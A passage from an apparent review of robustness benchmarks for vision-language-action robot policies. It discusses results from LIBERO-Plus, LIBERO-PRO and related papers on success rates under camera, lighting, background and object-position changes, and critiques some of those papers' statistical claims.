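| 100 : 100 | 0.217 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.4 |
| 100 : 200 | 0.164 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.3 |
| 100 : 300 | 0.010 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.6 |
| 100 : 400 | 0.059 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.9 |
| 100 : 500 | 0.145 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.5 |

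Every mixture greatly reduced the error in changed scenes and raised it in familiar ones. Tong and colleagues call the drop at 100 : 300 a phase transition, but most of it disappears at 100 : 400. A single poor training run could cause the drop, although the feature score, which is computed before training, falls at the same point. They also report a positive correlation between the feature score and robustness, but it is only 0.14 across the six rows. It rises to 0.62 without the first row, where robustness is zero by definition, but with five points a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

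They then tested policies on a real two-armed robot, comparing those trained on real video alone with those trained on CIFT's mixture. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

| Policy and task | Training video | Familiar | Lighting | Distractors | Background | Table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pick up toy | Real | 40% | 35% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| | Mixture | 70% | 70% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
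| π0, fold clothes | Real | 60% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| | Mixture | 80% | 80% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, pick up toy | Real | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mixture | 70% | 75% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The gains with new backgrounds and textures are far too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. But the robot tests didn't include a policy trained on any other mixture, so they support adding generated video but not CIFT's method for choosing how much to add. They are also appearance-shift tests, because training had not paired the new backgrounds with a different action.

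Tong and colleagues fine-tuned all of π0, so frozen weights can't explain why it failed with new backgrounds. Pretraining may still have helped with the milder changes. On the toy task, π0 trained on real video succeeded in 7 of 20 trials under new lighting and 6 of 20 with distractors, while Diffusion Policy failed every trial in both conditions. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference (p ≈ 0.01 and 0.02, Fisher's exact test), but the two policies differ in architecture and in earlier training on robot data.

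### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs in altered versions of LIBERO's scenes. Average success fell by 62 percentage points when they moved the main camera and by 60 when the arm started in a different pose. It fell by 40 points with image noise, 30 with new lighting, 30 with a new object layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with new backgrounds. The table gives success rates for five of the policies.

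| Policy | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA but uses a different fine-tuning recipe. Even with only the main camera, it beat OpenVLA by 67 points with new backgrounds and 64 with new lighting. π0 and π0-fast also share a pretrained backbone but represent actions differently, and their scores differ by 51 points when the camera is moved. Choices made after image pretraining can therefore affect scores a great deal, although fine-tuning may also have changed the encoders.

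The full version of OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist. The camera test moved only the main camera, so part of this policy's higher score comes from a second view that didn't change.

A policy can score highly with new backgrounds and still be using a shortcut, such as relying on the target object's usual position instead of locating it. When Fei and colleagues tested the two kinds of layout change separately, adding distractors had little effect on five of the policies, including π0, but moving the target object caused large drops in their scores.

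Another test changed the instruction but kept the scene. Policies trained to pick up alphabet soup had to pick up the tomato sauce beside it. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. This is a correlation-breaking test, because training had paired the scene with a different action. In a related test, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one.

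Discarding the spurious feature would not work here, because the policy needs to see the objects and their arrangement to act. Demonstrations that pair the same arrangement with several instructions would encourage the policy to use the text, as the third object did for Xing and colleagues' robot.

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned an OpenVLA-OFT policy on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new arm pose. On the camera test, it beat π0-fast, which scored 65.1%, by 27.7 points. Fei and colleagues report a lead of 37.2 points over the next best model, but that is the gain over their own starting policy. The training and test scenes came from the same automated process, so the test changes were more familiar to this policy than to the others.

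Combined changes consistently hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than they would have if their effects were independent. If two changes each cut an otherwise perfect policy's success rate to 80%, for example, independent effects would cut it to 64% when both occur. But in Xie and colleagues' simpler tasks, most pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change alone.

### Moved and missing objects

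In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how VLAs fail. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. An instruction such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

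These are individual illustrations, but Zhou and colleagues also measured success rates as they moved the target. The rates for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5, π0's successor, still succeeded in some trials up to about 0.4 units. On one set of ten tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

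Zhou and colleagues suggest that π0.5's larger architecture and more diverse training data explain its advantage. Xing and colleagues also cite π0.5 to support their account, because its developers largely avoided OXE and used data in which they fixed some factors and deliberately varied others. But π0.5 differs from π0 in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the data.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly since its release. The best of the ten policies Fei and colleagues originally tested scored 69.6% overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and 2.1 points less for π0.5. ΔWAM's policy reached 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, previously one of the hardest changes. Viewpoint changes and large rearrangements of the scene remain unresolved, according to the paper.

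*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) offers some evidence that the pretrained backbone matters for viewpoint changes. It applied its training method, JAM, to two backbones, Ovis-U1 and Wan, and compared each with a baseline on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With Ovis-U1, JAM solved 71 moved-camera tasks that the baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With Wan, the counts were 31 and 28. JAM's benefit therefore depended strongly on the backbone, although the two backbones differ in more than their image encoders.
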